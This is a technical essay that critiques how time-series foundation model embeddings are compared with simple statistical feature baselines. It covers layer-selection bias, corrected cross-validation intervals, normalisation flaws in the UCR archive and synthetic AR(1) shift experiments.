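In the study by Choi and colleagues, trends and mean shifts go up in some windows and down in others. The larger baseline includes the slope and the mean first difference but not their absolute values or squares, so a linear probe can make little use of either feature in this task. The baseline could still detect trends through the range, standard deviation and autocorrelations, which increase whether the trend goes up or down.

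Squared copies are more flexible than absolute ones. The windows in that study vary around a level of 0.5, so a shift in either direction moves the mean m away from 0.5, a distance that |m| doesn't measure. A probe given both m and m² can compute the square of that distance, since (m − 0.5)² = m² − m + 0.25. Without such copies, an embedding may beat the features only because the network's nonlinear steps can turn a signed quantity into a magnitude. That would be a real difference between the two representations, but adding one column to the features would remove it.

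### The best of twelve layers

A model has many candidate embeddings, one for each combination of layer and pooling method, while a feature baseline often has only one candidate. If the researcher reports the layer with the best test score, noise gives the embedding an advantage.

Suppose 12 layers all have a true score of 0.700, and each measured score has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives 3.258 as the expected distance between the largest and smallest of 12 standard normal draws. The distribution is symmetric, so the expected maximum is half of that, 1.629. The highest measured score will therefore average 0.700 + 0.02 × 1.629 ≈ 0.733. A feature baseline with the same true score would appear worse by 0.033 on average.

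| Equally good candidates | Average overstatement of the best one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.023 |
| 12 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.050 |

For the 39 candidate embeddings of each Toto window, the overstatement would be about 0.043. In practice, the noise is not independent, because all layers are tested on the same windows. If the noise in every pair of layers has correlation ρ, the overstatement shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. It also shrinks when one layer is much better than the rest. Even so, Jeon and colleagues measured an average penalty of 0.034 on EEG models.

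The remedy is to choose the layer on validation data and score it once on the test data. The chosen layer's validation score is still too high, but the choice did not depend on noise in the test data, so the layer's expected test score in the example is 0.700. The same rule applies when a researcher tries several feature sets and reports the best.

When selection on test data does occur, it matters which side benefits. Jain and colleagues took the best of six embedding variants and the best of four baselines by test accuracy. This favoured the embeddings, but they still lost to the baselines. In *TimEE* (2026), the "tuned" versions of the foundation models use the layer with the best average score over the evaluation datasets themselves. The same layer is used for every dataset, so much of the noise averages out and the bias is probably smaller than if a layer were chosen separately for each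 one.

### How certain is the gap?

Some test sets are easier than others for both probes, so the researcher should subtract the two scores within each split and then look at the spread of the gaps. Suppose five splits give these results:

| Split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Features | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gap | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

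The gaps average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives a 95% t-interval of 0.04 ± 0.012. Treating the rows as unrelated samples would give 0.04 ± 0.040, which leaves it unclear whether the embedding is better.

Even the paired interval is usually too narrow, because the splits reuse the same data. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their members, so the five gaps are not independent. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, studied the variance that comes from the choice of training set, and their correction is now common. For J splits whose gaps have variance σ², the ordinary squared standard error is σ²/J. The corrected one is

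(1/J + n_test/n_train) × σ²,

where n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. In five-fold cross-validation, the bracket rises from 0.20 to 0.45, so the interval becomes 1.5 times as wide, and the example gives 0.04 ± 0.019.

More repetitions shrink the first term but not the second. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, compares two classifiers on 100 splits. The ordinary test gives t = 2.611 and p = 0.005, and the corrected test gives t = 0.750 and p = 0.227. Johny and Sankoorikal's gain of 1.7 points had an ordinary interval of 0.1 to 3.3, but the corrected interval was −1.0 to 4.4, which includes zero.

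The correction assumes that each split uses all the data. In the study of Toto, each training set had only 500 of the 2,807 series, so two training sets shared about 89 series on average. The correction would probably be too severe in that case.

The meaning of an error bar also depends on what changed between runs. On a fixed split, a probe on a frozen embedding gives the same score every time, and Jeon and colleagues report that score without an error bar. On some of their other datasets, each random seed draws new subjects, so the spread includes differences between people.

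To claim that the features match the embedding, the researcher needs to set a margin in advance and show that the gap lies within it. An interval that includes zero is not enough, because it may also include a large gap. Johny and Sankoorikal used a margin of 3 points and required the whole 90% interval to fall between −3 and +3. Of their 18 comparisons between adapted and unadapted encoders, 12 passed with the correction where it applied. With a margin of 1 point, only 2 passed.

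## Mean and standard deviation on standard classification archives

Researchers usually compare new time series classifiers on the UCR archive, whose 128 datasets range from insect feeding to hand gestures. Henderson and colleagues tested how well a classifier performs on these datasets using only the mean and standard deviation of each series, neither of which depends on time order. They trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. They used 30 splits of each dataset, the archive's own and 29 random ones with the same class proportions.

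The mean and standard deviation alone beat chance on 69 datasets and gave 100% accuracy on two. Adding catch22 raised accuracy by an average of 33.7 percentage points on 124 datasets (the other four had too many missing values), so the two features are generally far from sufficient. But on 45 of the 124, the difference between 2 features and 24 was not significant in a test corrected for overlapping splits. Noisy scores on small datasets may have obscured a real gain in some of these cases. Even so, a high score on one of these 45 datasets is weak evidence that a classifier uses temporal patterns.

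### Level and spread in data that should have neither

These scores are surprising because much of the archive is supposed to be normalised. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes the older datasets as z-normalised (each series has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) and the newer ones as raw where possible. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) counts 85 older datasets and 43 newer ones, and reports that only some of the newer ones lack normalisation. If so, the two features could be informative on at most 43 datasets. They beat chance on 69, so at least 26 of the successes came from datasets whose series should not differ in mean or standard deviation.

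Faulty normalisation explains some of the accuracy of the mean and standard deviation on these archives. Henderson and Fulcher (2026), in *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, mention ECG200, a heartbeat dataset in which the sum of the squared values alone classifies every series correctly. If the normalisation had worked, that sum would be the same for all series of the same length.

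The 2023 paper does not define chance level. If it means one divided by the number of classes, a classifier that always predicts the most common class will beat chance on any unbalanced dataset, even when the mean and standard deviation are the same for every example. The figure of 69 may therefore be too high, but this doesn't affect the two perfect scores.

### Two perfect scores and a tilted camera

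The first perfect score was on GunPointOldVersusYoung. Each series gives the horizontal position of an actor's hand, frame by frame, as the actor raises it to point and lowers it again. The task is to tell a younger actor from an older one. The younger actor's series have a lower mean and vary less, which Henderson and colleagues attribute to a shorter body and a shorter arm. The second perfect score was on InsectEPGRegularTrain, which contains recordings of the voltage in a circuit connecting an insect to its food. Each class has its own typical voltage, so the mean is enough to tell the classes apart.

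Both cues are real, but they depend on the equipment, and a small change to it can spoil them. In *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, Wu, Der and Keogh (2021) shifted series from the original GunPoint dataset by about as much as tilting the camera 1.9 degrees would, and the accuracy of six early classifiers fell sharply. An early classifier must answer before the series ends, so it cannot first subtract the mean of the whole series. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier can subtract that mean, so it would not be affected. In the insect data, recalibrating the amplifier could do the same damage by shifting the voltage of every class.

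Level and spread can still be useful in some applications. Henderson and colleagues cite a set of EEG recordings in which the standard deviation alone separates epileptic activity from recordings of people resting with their eyes open, a task to which others had applied wavelets and multi-layer neural networks. Such a cue may not work on later recordings made with different electrodes or settings, and the test score won't show this if all the test data came from the original session.

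### More features, lower accuracy

Henderson and colleagues also tried the two features on functional MRI scans from 48 people with schizophrenia and 118 without. Each scan had 152 measurements over time for each of 82 brain regions. A linear classifier trained on the mean and standard deviation of every region (164 inputs per person) reached a balanced accuracy of 67.5%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two groups, so guessing gives 50%. Adding catch22 for every region lowered balanced accuracy to 63.6% (p = 0.003 in the corrected test).

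This result is more likely due to overfitting than to information about the dynamics making the diagnosis harder. Adding catch22 increased the number of inputs from 164 to 1,968, while ten-fold cross-validation left about 149 people in each training set. Even the smaller model had more inputs than people and could fit the training labels perfectly. The extra inputs gave the larger model more opportunities to fit accidental differences between the groups.

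Both models also used the same regularisation setting, C = 1. In their later study, Henderson and Fulcher used cross-validation to choose C for logistic regression on the UCR datasets. The median was 2.78 for catch22 and 0.05 for tsfresh, a library of 783 features, so the larger set needed a penalty about 56 times as strong. The brain-scan model with 1,968 inputs therefore probably needed a stronger penalty than C = 1 provides. The result shows that the extra features made classification worse overall in this setup. It doesn't settle whether brain dynamics carry information about schizophrenia.

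Bryant, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting interpretable signatures of whole-brain dynamics through systematic comparison*, studied the same participants again with a better design. They trained classifiers on all features combined and also on one feature at a time across all regions, so every single-feature classifier had 82 inputs. Simple statistics of individual regions again did surprisingly well, though adding measures of how regions vary together generally helped.

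Their quality checks also give reason to doubt the 67.5%. People with schizophrenia moved their heads more in the scanner than the controls did, and movement can change the spread of the signal. Only one patient and one control were excluded for moving too much, so most of this difference probably remained. The patients were also about five years older on average, and a smaller share of them were women. A simple baseline and a neural network can both use such differences, so equal accuracy would not show that either had found a sign of the illness.

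### Pretrained models on the same datasets

By 2026, there were enough pretrained models to test against a feature baseline on the whole archive. Feofanov and colleagues compared Catch22+, which adds the means and standard deviations of eight patches to catch22, with frozen embeddings. The embeddings came from MOMENT, Chronos-2, TiRex (a recurrent forecasting model), NuTime (a small model pretrained for classification), their own MantisV2 (pretrained only on synthetic series), and other models. The table gives average accuracy in percent. UEA is a companion archive of multichannel series.

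| Representation | UCR (128 datasets), random forest | UEA (27), random forest | Human activity (7 tasks), random forest | EEG (11 tasks), random forest | UCR, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch22+ | 79.69 | 69.63 | 64.81 | 69.69 | 77.04 |
| MOMENT | 77.89 | 69.91 | 67.89 | 70.23 | 79.84 |
| NuTime | 77.32 | 71.99 | 73.82 | 69.19 | 79.05 |
| Chronos-2 | 80.02 | 69.67 | 68.49 | 72.42 | 82.44 |
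| TiRex | 80.13 | 69.52 | 69.93 | 72.21 | 82.02 |
| MantisV2 | 81.95 | 74.20 | 75.62 | 73.63 | 83.60 |

With a random forest, Catch22+ beats MOMENT and NuTime on UCR. It trails Chronos-2 and TiRex by less than half a point and MantisV2 by 2.3 points. Switching to logistic regression raises every embedding's score by roughly 2 points, but Catch22+ drops by more than 2.5 and ranks last in the study. Its 38 features probably need a classifier that can apply and combine thresholds.

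It seems fairest to give each representation its better classifier, as the paper's final comparison does. Catch22+ and MOMENT are then practically tied, at 79.69 and 79.84. NuTime is still slightly behind Catch22+, but Chronos-2 is now 2.75 points ahead of it and MantisV2 is 3.9 points ahead. So a few dozen statistics beat MOMENT on UCR with only one of the two classifiers, while MantisV2 beats Catch22+ with both.

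The UCR results may favor MantisV2 somewhat, because its developers used UCR accuracy to choose its architecture. They also relied partly on UCR results to choose each model's layer and Catch22+ itself. But MantisV2 also beats Catch22+ by 4 to 11 points on the other three collections, which had little influence on MantisV2's design.

On the two datasets with perfect scores, the models that discard the level of the series score lower. With a random forest, Catch22+ gets 100% on both. MOMENT gets 96.0% on the actors and 93.0% on the insects, and Chronos-2 gets 97.8% and 95.2%. Both models normalise the level away before their first layer, so their scores must come mostly from the shape of the series. MantisV2, which also receives patch means and standard deviations of the raw series, gets 99.7% and 100%.

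### One dataset can change the ranking

On human activity, Catch22+ is behind all five embeddings in the table. Much of the gap comes from MP50, which records the military press, a weightlifting exercise, as 50 coordinates of body parts. Catch22+ scores 36.0% on MP50 and MOMENT scores 74.3%. If I average only the other six tasks, Catch22+ rises to 69.6%, ahead of MOMENT at 66.8% and Chronos-2 at 68.8%.

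Catch22+ scores 57.2% on the same exercise with only 8 of the coordinates, so adding the other coordinates lowered its accuracy by 21 points. All five embeddings in the table improved with the extra coordinates.

The EEG average is also sensitive to a single task. NuTime averages half a point below Catch22+ because it scores 66.0% on classifying types of eye blink, where Catch22+ scores 99.6%. On the other ten tasks, NuTime averages 2.8 points higher. Four of the 11 tasks add mostly noise, since they have two classes each and all six representations in the table score between 49% and 58% on them. The differences are clearest in sleep staging, which has six classes and tens of thousands of training windows. MantisV2 beats Catch22+ by 4 to 8 points on it, while MOMENT beats Catch22+ in two of the four comparisons and loses in the other two.

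Two of the collections also include tests with changed equipment. In one activity task, the training data come from three phone models and the test data from a watch. Catch22+ scores 97.4% when training and test both mix all the devices, but 48.1% on the unseen watch. MantisV2 falls from 98.5% to 58.2%, and MOMENT from 93.0% to 30.8%, even though MOMENT normalises away the level and spread of its input. The watch is worn on the wrist, so it differs from the phones in the movements it records as well as in its calibration. In a sleep dataset with an unseen recording machine, Catch22+ falls from 75.1% to 71.0%, while MOMENT stays at about 74%. Normalisation may have helped there, but it clearly does not protect against new devices in general.

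### A stronger classifier for the same features

Merlin and Silva (2026), in *TS2TabPFN*, kept the features simple and replaced the classifier with TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. TabPFN uses the labelled rows of a new table to predict labels for the unlabelled rows, without updating its weights. Merlin and Silva gave it one row per series, with columns from catch22, tsfresh or MultiROCKET, which summarises the output of random convolutional filters.

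On 134 datasets from UCR and UEA, the MultiROCKET version averaged 86.27% accuracy. HIVE-COTE 2.0, a slow, specialised ensemble that had been the strongest method on these archives, averaged 86.74%. The MultiROCKET version won on 69 datasets, lost on 60 and tied on 5, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.669). So a classifier pretrained on tables roughly matched HIVE-COTE 2.0 using features not trained on time series. But random filters are much harder to interpret than a mean or a slope, and the catch22 version ranked last of the three.

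The regression results show how much the final predictor can matter. The tsfresh version had a lower error than FreshPRINCE on 51 of the 55 datasets. FreshPRINCE also uses tsfresh features but passes them to an ensemble of decision trees, so most of the improvement presumably came from TabPFN. Merlin and Silva did not run TabPFN on embeddings from time series models, which might have improved as much. The RocketPFN comparison used the same classifier for random filters and embeddings, and the random filters did better on most datasets.

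### What an archive average measures

Archive accuracy is a reasonable guide for choosing a feature extractor for similar data. It is a weaker guide to what a representation contains, partly because it also depends on the classifier. In *Beyond Task-Specific Classifiers*, Fang, Xie and colleagues object to the usual evaluation for this reason, and *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (2026) responds by testing MOMENT and Mantis with the same five classifiers. Using the same classifiers makes the comparison between models fairer but does not show which property of the series produced the score.

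The labels are the larger obstacle, since classes in real data differ in many ways at once. With a random forest, Catch22+ beats MantisV2 by 13 points on SemgHandMovementCh2, which contains muscle signals, and loses by 38 points on PigCVP, which contains blood pressure from pigs. We can't determine from the scores alone whether frequency, pulse shape or something else accounts for either gap. An average over datasets hides even that the gaps go in opposite directions. The datasets also aren't independent evidence, since ten of the 128 in UCR concern the outlines of finger bones.

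Classifying many UCR datasets also depends less on temporal order than their format suggests. Feofanov and colleagues gave TabPFN the raw series, with each time point as a column. Shuffling the columns in the same way for every series would remove the order of events but keep all the information in the table. TabPFN averaged 78.06%, slightly more than the 77.89% for MOMENT with a random forest. This approach works when the series are aligned, so that the value at step 50 means the same thing in each of them, but on ShapeletSim, which has two classes, TabPFN scored 47.8% while Catch22+ scored 97.0%.

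Removing the mean and standard deviation from every series first can make the archive more informative. Henderson and Fulcher did this for 124 datasets and compared six feature libraries, using the same kind of penalised logistic regression for each. They added three baselines: 101 quantiles, 200 Fourier coefficients, and both together. Although the libraries range from 22 features to 783, 85.3% of the pairwise comparisons were ties. The largest library, tsfresh, did best, winning 29% of its comparisons with other sets. On some datasets, the quantiles and Fourier coefficients were enough to perform strongly, even though the mean and standard deviation no longer carried any information.

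## A controlled test with synthetic shifts

Classes in the UCR archive differ in many ways at once, so a score there rarely shows which property a representation captures. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their own series, with one known change in each window. They were motivated by statistical process control, in which engineers monitor a manufacturing process for signs that it has left its normal state. These engineers treat a jump in the mean, an increase in variance and a steady drift as different faults with different practical consequences. The study tested how well a linear probe on an embedding could distinguish these changes, and how this varied as the changes became smaller.

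### Windows from an AR(1) process

All the series come from a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), in which each value depends on the one before:

x(t) = μ + φ·(x(t−1) − μ) + ε(t)

Here μ is the mean and ε(t) is normal noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently at each step. The coefficient φ, called the persistence, is the share of each deviation from the mean that carries over to the next step. With φ = 0.6, a value 0.10 above the mean is followed, on average, by a value 0.06 above it and then one 0.036 above it. The correlation between values k steps apart is φᵏ.

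If φ is between −1 and 1, the process can be stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. Penn State's *Time Series Basics* derives the variance in two steps. Each deviation is φ times the previous one plus independent noise, so the variance must equal φ² times itself plus σ². Solving for it gives

variance = σ² / (1 − φ²).

At φ = 1 the process is a random walk, which has no tendency to return to its mean. Above 1, deviations grow exponentially.

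Choi and colleagues set μ = 0.5, σ = 0.06 and φ = 0.6 in their main test. The variance is then 0.0036/0.64 = 0.005625, and the standard deviation is 0.075. They generated windows of 128 points in four classes:

- **Stationary:** the process runs without any change.
- **Mean shift:** the mean moves by 0.2 to 0.6, up or down, halfway through the window.
- **Variance shift:** σ lies between 0.03 and 0.06 in the first half and between 0.12 and 0.20 in the second.
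- **Trend:** a straight ramp, up or down, adds a total change of 0.3 to 0.6 over the window.

These ranges apply at full strength, s = 1, and smaller values of s shrink every change. At s = 0.25, a mean shift is between 0.05 and 0.15, and the two noise levels move a quarter of the way from 0.06 to their full-strength values. As s approaches 0, all four classes converge to the stationary process.

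### Scores as the shifts weaken

The researchers trained a four-class linear probe on embeddings from Chronos-2, MOMENT and TOTEM. They trained their two feature baselines, the order-free Stats-LR and the larger Stats+Dynamics-LR, on the same task. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over five random seeds.

| Representation | s = 1 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stats+Dynamics-LR | 0.975 | 0.617 | 0.384 |
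| Stats-LR | 0.959 | 0.501 | 0.323 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.924 | 0.680 | 0.396 |
| MOMENT | 0.891 | 0.620 | 0.373 |
| TOTEM | 0.741 | 0.436 | 0.268 |

With strong shifts, both baselines beat all three models. At a quarter of full strength, Chronos-2 leads the larger baseline by 0.063. MOMENT and the larger baseline differ by 0.003, which is no bigger than the variation between seeds.

At s = 0.12, every score is low. TOTEM barely beats random guessing, which would score about 0.25 with four equally common classes. Chronos-2 scores 0.012 higher than the larger baseline and MOMENT scores 0.011 lower, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.005 to 0.011. Both gaps are too small to matter much in practice.

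According to the study's confusion matrices, the probes on Chronos-2 and MOMENT still identify many variance shifts when the changes are weak, whereas the probe on TOTEM misclassifies many mean shifts as stationary.

Choi and colleagues conclude that pretrained representations capture weak deviations better than the hand-crafted features do. This fairly describes the scores for Chronos-2, but the advantage may be only over the particular statistics in these two baselines, not over simple statistics in general. The paper also does not report how many windows the probes trained on or how strongly they were regularised, and either could favour the representations or the baselines.

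### Why order-free statistics suffice for strong shifts

Stats-LR scores 0.959 on a task about change over time, although none of its features depend on order. Choi and colleagues do not derive the reason, but their parameter ranges allow a calculation. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, uses the middle of each range: a mean shift of 0.4, a trend of 0.45, and noise levels of 0.045 and 0.16.

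Excess kurtosis equals the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, where the fourth cumulant is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean minus three times the squared variance. For a sum of independent parts, the variances add, and so do the fourth cumulants. Normal noise has a fourth cumulant of 0, so when a window contains noise plus a mean shift or a trend, its fourth cumulant comes entirely from the shift or trend, while its variance comes from both.

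A mean shift of size Δ puts half of the values Δ/2 below the centre and half Δ/2 above it. Its variance is Δ²/4, and its fourth cumulant is Δ⁴/16 − 3Δ⁴/16 = −Δ⁴/8. With Δ = 0.4 and the noise variance of 0.005625, the excess kurtosis is

−0.0032 / (0.04 + 0.005625)² ≈ −1.5.

A ramp with a total rise of α has a variance of α²/12 and a fourth cumulant of −α⁴/120. With α = 0.45, the result is

−0.000342 / (0.016875 + 0.005625)² ≈ −0.7.

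The variance shift needs a different formula because it mixes two normal distributions with the same mean. If their variances are v₁ and v₂, the excess kurtosis is 3·((v₂ − v₁)/(v₂ + v₁))². Persistence is the same in both halves, so σ² can replace each variance in the formula. This gives 3·(0.0236/0.0276)² ≈ +2.2, if we ignore the few steps after the midpoint in which the process adjusts. *Testing normality for unconditionally heteroscedastic macroeconomic variables* (2017) cites earlier work suggesting that changes in variance may also explain the large kurtosis of financial series.

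The standard deviation adds a second clue. The table shows the expected value of both statistics for mid-range parameters.

| Class | Standard deviation, s = 1 | Excess kurtosis, s = 1 | Standard deviation, s = 0.12 | Excess kurtosis, s = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Mean shift | 0.214 | −1.5 | 0.079 | −0.02 |
| Trend | 0.150 | −0.7 | 0.077 | −0.002 |
| Variance shift | 0.147 | +2.2 | 0.082 | +0.13 |

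At full strength, the standard deviation separates stationary windows from the rest. It barely distinguishes a trend from a variance shift, but their kurtosis differs by almost 3. These two statistics, which ignore the order of the values, are therefore enough to separate typical windows from each class.

Some windows remain ambiguous. A mean shift of 0.26 and a trend of 0.45 give the same standard deviation, and their excess kurtosis values, −1.1 and −0.7, are closer together than those of the mid-range examples. The quantiles in Stats-LR may help with such cases, but the classes overlap enough that a few errors would be unsurprising.

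This also gives the baselines an advantage unrelated to time order. Chronos-2 and MOMENT standardise their input, and *TOTEM* (2024) describes a similar step, so none of the three models receives the differences in standard deviation. The study did not refit the baselines to standardised windows, which would show how much of their lead at s = 1 depends on those differences.

### Where the same statistics fail

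When the shifts are weak, these differences almost disappear. In a stationary window of n independent values, the sampling variance of kurtosis is about 24/n. This is the one-variable case of a formula in *Multivariate Normality test for colored data* (2022). With 128 values, the standard error is 0.43. Neighbouring values in an AR(1) window are correlated, which raises the standard error to about 0.49 with the correction for dependence in *A random-projection based procedure to test if a stationary process is Gaussian* (2009). At s = 0.12, even the variance shift changes the expected kurtosis by only 0.13.

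The effect on kurtosis shrinks so quickly because it depends on high powers of the change. Once the noise dominates the variance, halving a mean shift or a trend divides its effect on kurtosis by about 16. Halving a variance shift divides the effect by about 4. The difference between the averages of the first and second halves, however, is proportional to the mean shift.

That difference remains useful at s = 0.12. The average of n values from an AR(1) process has a standard error of about σ/((1 − φ)√n), which is 0.15/8 = 0.019 for half a window. The difference between the means of two halves has a standard error of about 0.027. A mid-range mean shift at this s is 0.048, or 1.8 standard errors.

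To see what this means for a classifier, take a collection of windows in which half are stationary and half have a mid-range mean shift at s = 0.12. With the best threshold on each feature, the approximate accuracy would be:

- 51% from kurtosis;
- 60% from the standard deviation;
- 75% from the absolute difference between the two half-window means.

Neither baseline contains the last feature. It has to be an absolute value because the shifts occur in both directions, and a linear probe cannot compute an absolute value from a signed difference.

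The same limit applies to the mean and the slope, which the larger baseline already includes. At s = 0.12, a shift in the second half moves the mean of the whole window by 0.024, with a standard error of 0.013, so the change is again 1.8 standard errors. The regression slope changes by about 1.6 standard errors for a mean shift and 1.2 for a trend. However, the mean is useful only in designs where every window has the same starting level, and instance normalisation removes this information before any of the three models could use it.

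Variance shifts are simpler because the second half is always noisier. Comparing the spread of first differences in the two halves would give a signal of about 1.6 standard errors at s = 0.12, with no need for an absolute value.

The advantage of Chronos-2 on weak shifts may therefore come from comparing parts of the window, since the feature sets included no such comparison. At s = 0.25, where Chronos-2 leads by 0.063, the half-window difference for a mean shift is 3.8 standard errors. A baseline with features that compare parts of the window should score considerably higher than 0.617, but the study did not test one, and the published scores are not enough to determine whether it would match Chronos-2.

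Features computed on half-windows can exploit the fact that every abrupt change occurs at the midpoint, but so can the probe on the embedding, which trains on the same windows. A broader test could use features that do not assume a midpoint. For example, established feature libraries already include the largest changes in mean and in variance between consecutive stretches of a series. The patch means and standard deviations in Catch22+, paired with a random forest, would also cover most of what is missing.

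### Longer windows favour Chronos-2

Choi and colleagues repeated the test with windows of 64 to 512 points. The table shows macro-F1 at s = 0.12.

| Representation | 64 points | 128 points | 256 points | 512 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.347 | 0.396 | 0.500 | 0.643 |
| MOMENT | 0.339 | 0.373 | 0.442 | 0.501 |
| Stats+Dynamics-LR | 0.345 | 0.384 | 0.442 | 0.503 |
| Stats-LR | 0.293 | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.377 |
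| TOTEM | 0.251 | 0.268 | 0.297 | 0.349 |

Chronos-2 ties with the larger baseline at 64 points and leads it by 0.140 at 512. This is the clearest evidence in the study that one of the models provides information that these features do not. At s = 0.25, its lead grows from 0.030 to 0.134 over the same range. With strong shifts, the baselines stay ahead at every length, though the gap narrows to 0.021 at 512 points, where both baselines reach 0.990.

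MOMENT almost exactly matches the larger baseline at all four lengths in the table. It has no lead even at 512 values, its standard input length, though the shorter windows might have put it at a disadvantage. It does better than the baseline on moderate shifts, scoring 0.789 against 0.757 at 512 values.

The missing-feature explanation predicts much of this pattern. The expected kurtosis of a weakly shifted window does not grow with its length. The standard error of the kurtosis shrinks, but at 512 points it is still more than 0.2, far larger than the effect of a mean shift or trend. Between 128 and 512 points, however, the half-window difference for a mean shift grows from 1.8 to 3.6 standard errors. In the earlier collection of stationary and mean-shifted windows, accuracy would rise from 75% to about 95% using that difference, but only from about 60% to 70% using the standard deviation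 alone. Over the same range of lengths, the measured macro-F1 rises by 0.247 for Chronos-2 and by only 0.054 for Stats-LR.

This agreement doesn't prove that the Chronos-2 embedding contains a half-window difference, because other comparisons between early and late values would also become more reliable in longer windows. The obvious next test is therefore a baseline that includes such comparisons, preferably at 512 points, where the two explanations are easiest to distinguish.

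### When persistence varies between windows

In a second version of the experiment, each window had its own persistence, drawn from between 0.3 and 0.9. All four classes used the same distribution, so persistence alone could not predict the label. The table shows the effect on macro-F1 for windows of 128 points at s = 0.25.

| Representation | Fixed persistence | Random persistence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
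| Chronos-2 | 0.680 | 0.662 | −0.018 |
| MOMENT | 0.620 | 0.599 | −0.021 |
| TOTEM | 0.436 | 0.378 | −0.058 |
| Stats+Dynamics-LR | 0.617 | 0.552 | −0.065 |
| Stats-LR | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.080 |

The two baselines lose the most. One likely reason is that persistence (φ) changes the spread of a window, which the baselines use as evidence of a shift. By the variance formula, a stationary window has a standard deviation of 0.063 when φ = 0.3 and 0.138 when φ = 0.9. At φ = 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.09, the same as for a window with φ = 0.6 and a mid-range mean shift at s = 0.25. Random persistence also makes the autocorrelations vary, so the increase caused by a mean shift or trend is harder to detect.

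Chronos-2 and MOMENT receive standardised windows, so their probes never depended on raw spread. That may explain why they lose less, but it can't be the whole explanation, because TOTEM also normalises its input and loses almost as much as the larger baseline.

Choi and colleagues interpret the similar results in the two versions as evidence that the probes detect the shifts themselves and not a side effect of persistence. This is convincing for Chronos-2 and MOMENT. But the fixed value of φ made the task easier for the baselines, so a comparison at fixed persistence somewhat overstates their performance. With random persistence, Chronos-2 leads the larger baseline by 0.110 at s = 0.25 and by 0.044 at s = 0.12. At 512 points, its lead is about 0.20 at both strengths.

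The two versions, four lengths and three strengths with published scores give 24 settings. Stats+Dynamics-LR beats Chronos-2 in all eight settings with strong shifts and scores lower in the other 16, although one of those gaps is only 0.002. It beats TOTEM in all 24.

### Predicting persistence

Choi and colleagues also tested whether embeddings encode persistence. They generated windows with φ between 0.3 and 1.1, this time without shifts, and trained linear regressors to predict φ.

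| Representation | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.041 | 0.964 |
| MOMENT | 0.058 | 0.931 |
| Stats+Dynamics-LR | 0.061 | 0.910 |
| Stats-LR | 0.089 | 0.811 |
| TOTEM | 0.121 | 0.659 |

Persistence, φ, is a property of time order, but order-free statistics can still predict it with an R² of 0.811 because it affects the variance of the values, σ²/(1 − φ²). The noise level σ is 0.06 in every window, so the variance depends only on φ, and a regressor can infer φ from the spread of the values.

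This leak is strongest when persistence is high. At φ = 0.9, an estimate of φ based only on the standard deviation of a 128-point window has a standard error of about 0.04, by a large-sample approximation. An estimate based on the lag-1 autocorrelation is hardly more precise. At φ = 0.3, where the standard deviation changes little with φ, the standard errors are about 0.21 using the standard deviation and 0.08 using the autocorrelation. Windows with φ well above 1 are recognisable by their high kurtosis. At φ = 1.1, deviations grow by a factor of about 200,000 over 128 steps, so nearly all the variation occurs at the end and the excess kurtosis is about 8, whatever the noise level.

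The leak makes Chronos-2's result more impressive, because the model beats both baselines even though standardisation removes the raw variance that they can use. Its error may also be close to the minimum that the data allow. If φ is spread evenly over the range, random variation in 128-point windows would give even an efficient estimator an average error of roughly 0.04. TOTEM's loss to Stats-LR is less informative, because the order-free baseline could use the variance, which TOTEM's normalisation removes. Choosing a new σ for every window would remove this clue, and similar designs can prevent such leaks in other tests.

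The larger baseline has a different weakness. Its lag-1 autocorrelation estimates φ well for stationary windows but falls as φ rises above 1. At φ = 1.1 it is about 0.91, lower than a random walk typically gives, because the last values in an explosive series are very large and the final one has no successor to pair with. Regressing each value on the previous one would recover φ almost exactly in such a window, so the baseline again lacks a simple feature that suits the task, as it did with the weak shifts.

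Choi and colleagues also measured how far embeddings move as φ increases. The distance grows smoothly in all three models, with no jump at φ = 1, where the process stops being stationary in the classical sense. This is unsurprising in short windows, since 128 points from a process with φ = 0.99 look much like 128 points from a random walk. They found the same growth after z-scoring and took it as evidence that the embeddings capture more than scale. That check adds little if it means standardising the windows, because the models already do so internally. The regression scores are better evidence that the embeddings capture persistence.

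### Does one embedding give access to many kinds of change?

The authors' main conclusion is that a linear probe can detect mean shifts, variance changes, trends and persistence from the same foundation model embedding. They suggest using one embedding as a first stage in monitoring, before classical detectors, so that fewer faults need a separate method.

The results support a narrower version of this idea. Linear probes can recover all four properties from a single Chronos-2 embedding, and they do so better than from either baseline unless the shifts are strong. But the larger feature set also makes all four recoverable, with about twenty numbers. It classifies strong shifts better than any of the models and predicts persistence with an R² of 0.910. The evidence that foundation models as a group have an advantage is weaker still, because MOMENT often performs about as well as this baseline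 and TOTEM always performs worse on shifts. The study did not run a classical process-control detector, so it cannot show how much users would gain or lose by replacing several specialised methods with one embedding.

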